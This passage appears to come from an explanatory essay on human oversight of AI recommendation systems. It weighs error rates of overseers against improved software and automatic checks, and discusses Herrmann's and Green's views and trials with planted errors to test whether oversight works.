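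Spending on the AI may reduce errors more than spending on an overseer. If better software reduces the error rate from 5% to 3%, it prevents 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations without any wrong overrides. The overseer in the first section's example would add 17.5 errors to the original system's total. Automatic checks are an even better option when the errors are broken rules, because a few lines of code can compare every claim with the income limit and work as well on the five-hundredth claim of the day as on the first.

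*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a choice between using only highly reliable AI and using less reliable AI under strict human oversight. The second option keeps people's skills in use but demands a lot of them. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the same overseer would leave 120 errors in 1,000 final decisions. To match an unsupervised AI that is wrong 5% of the time, she would have to catch 95% of the errors without overriding any more of the correct recommendations.

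Experts are still needed as AI improves, because somebody has to establish that the new version makes fewer errors. In medicine, this usually requires experts and data on patient outcomes. An automatic check finds only the errors its programmer thought of, whereas the hotline staff often made up for a fault that nobody had foreseen. Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is also too broad, because it fits most of the bail judges but not the hotline staff.

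Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the oversight it plans will work. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm's use. A trial that mixes planted errors with recommendations confirmed to be correct could provide some of that evidence. Before buying the system, the agency could run the trial with the staff, caseloads and override rules it intends to use, and compare the final decisions with those of the AI alone.
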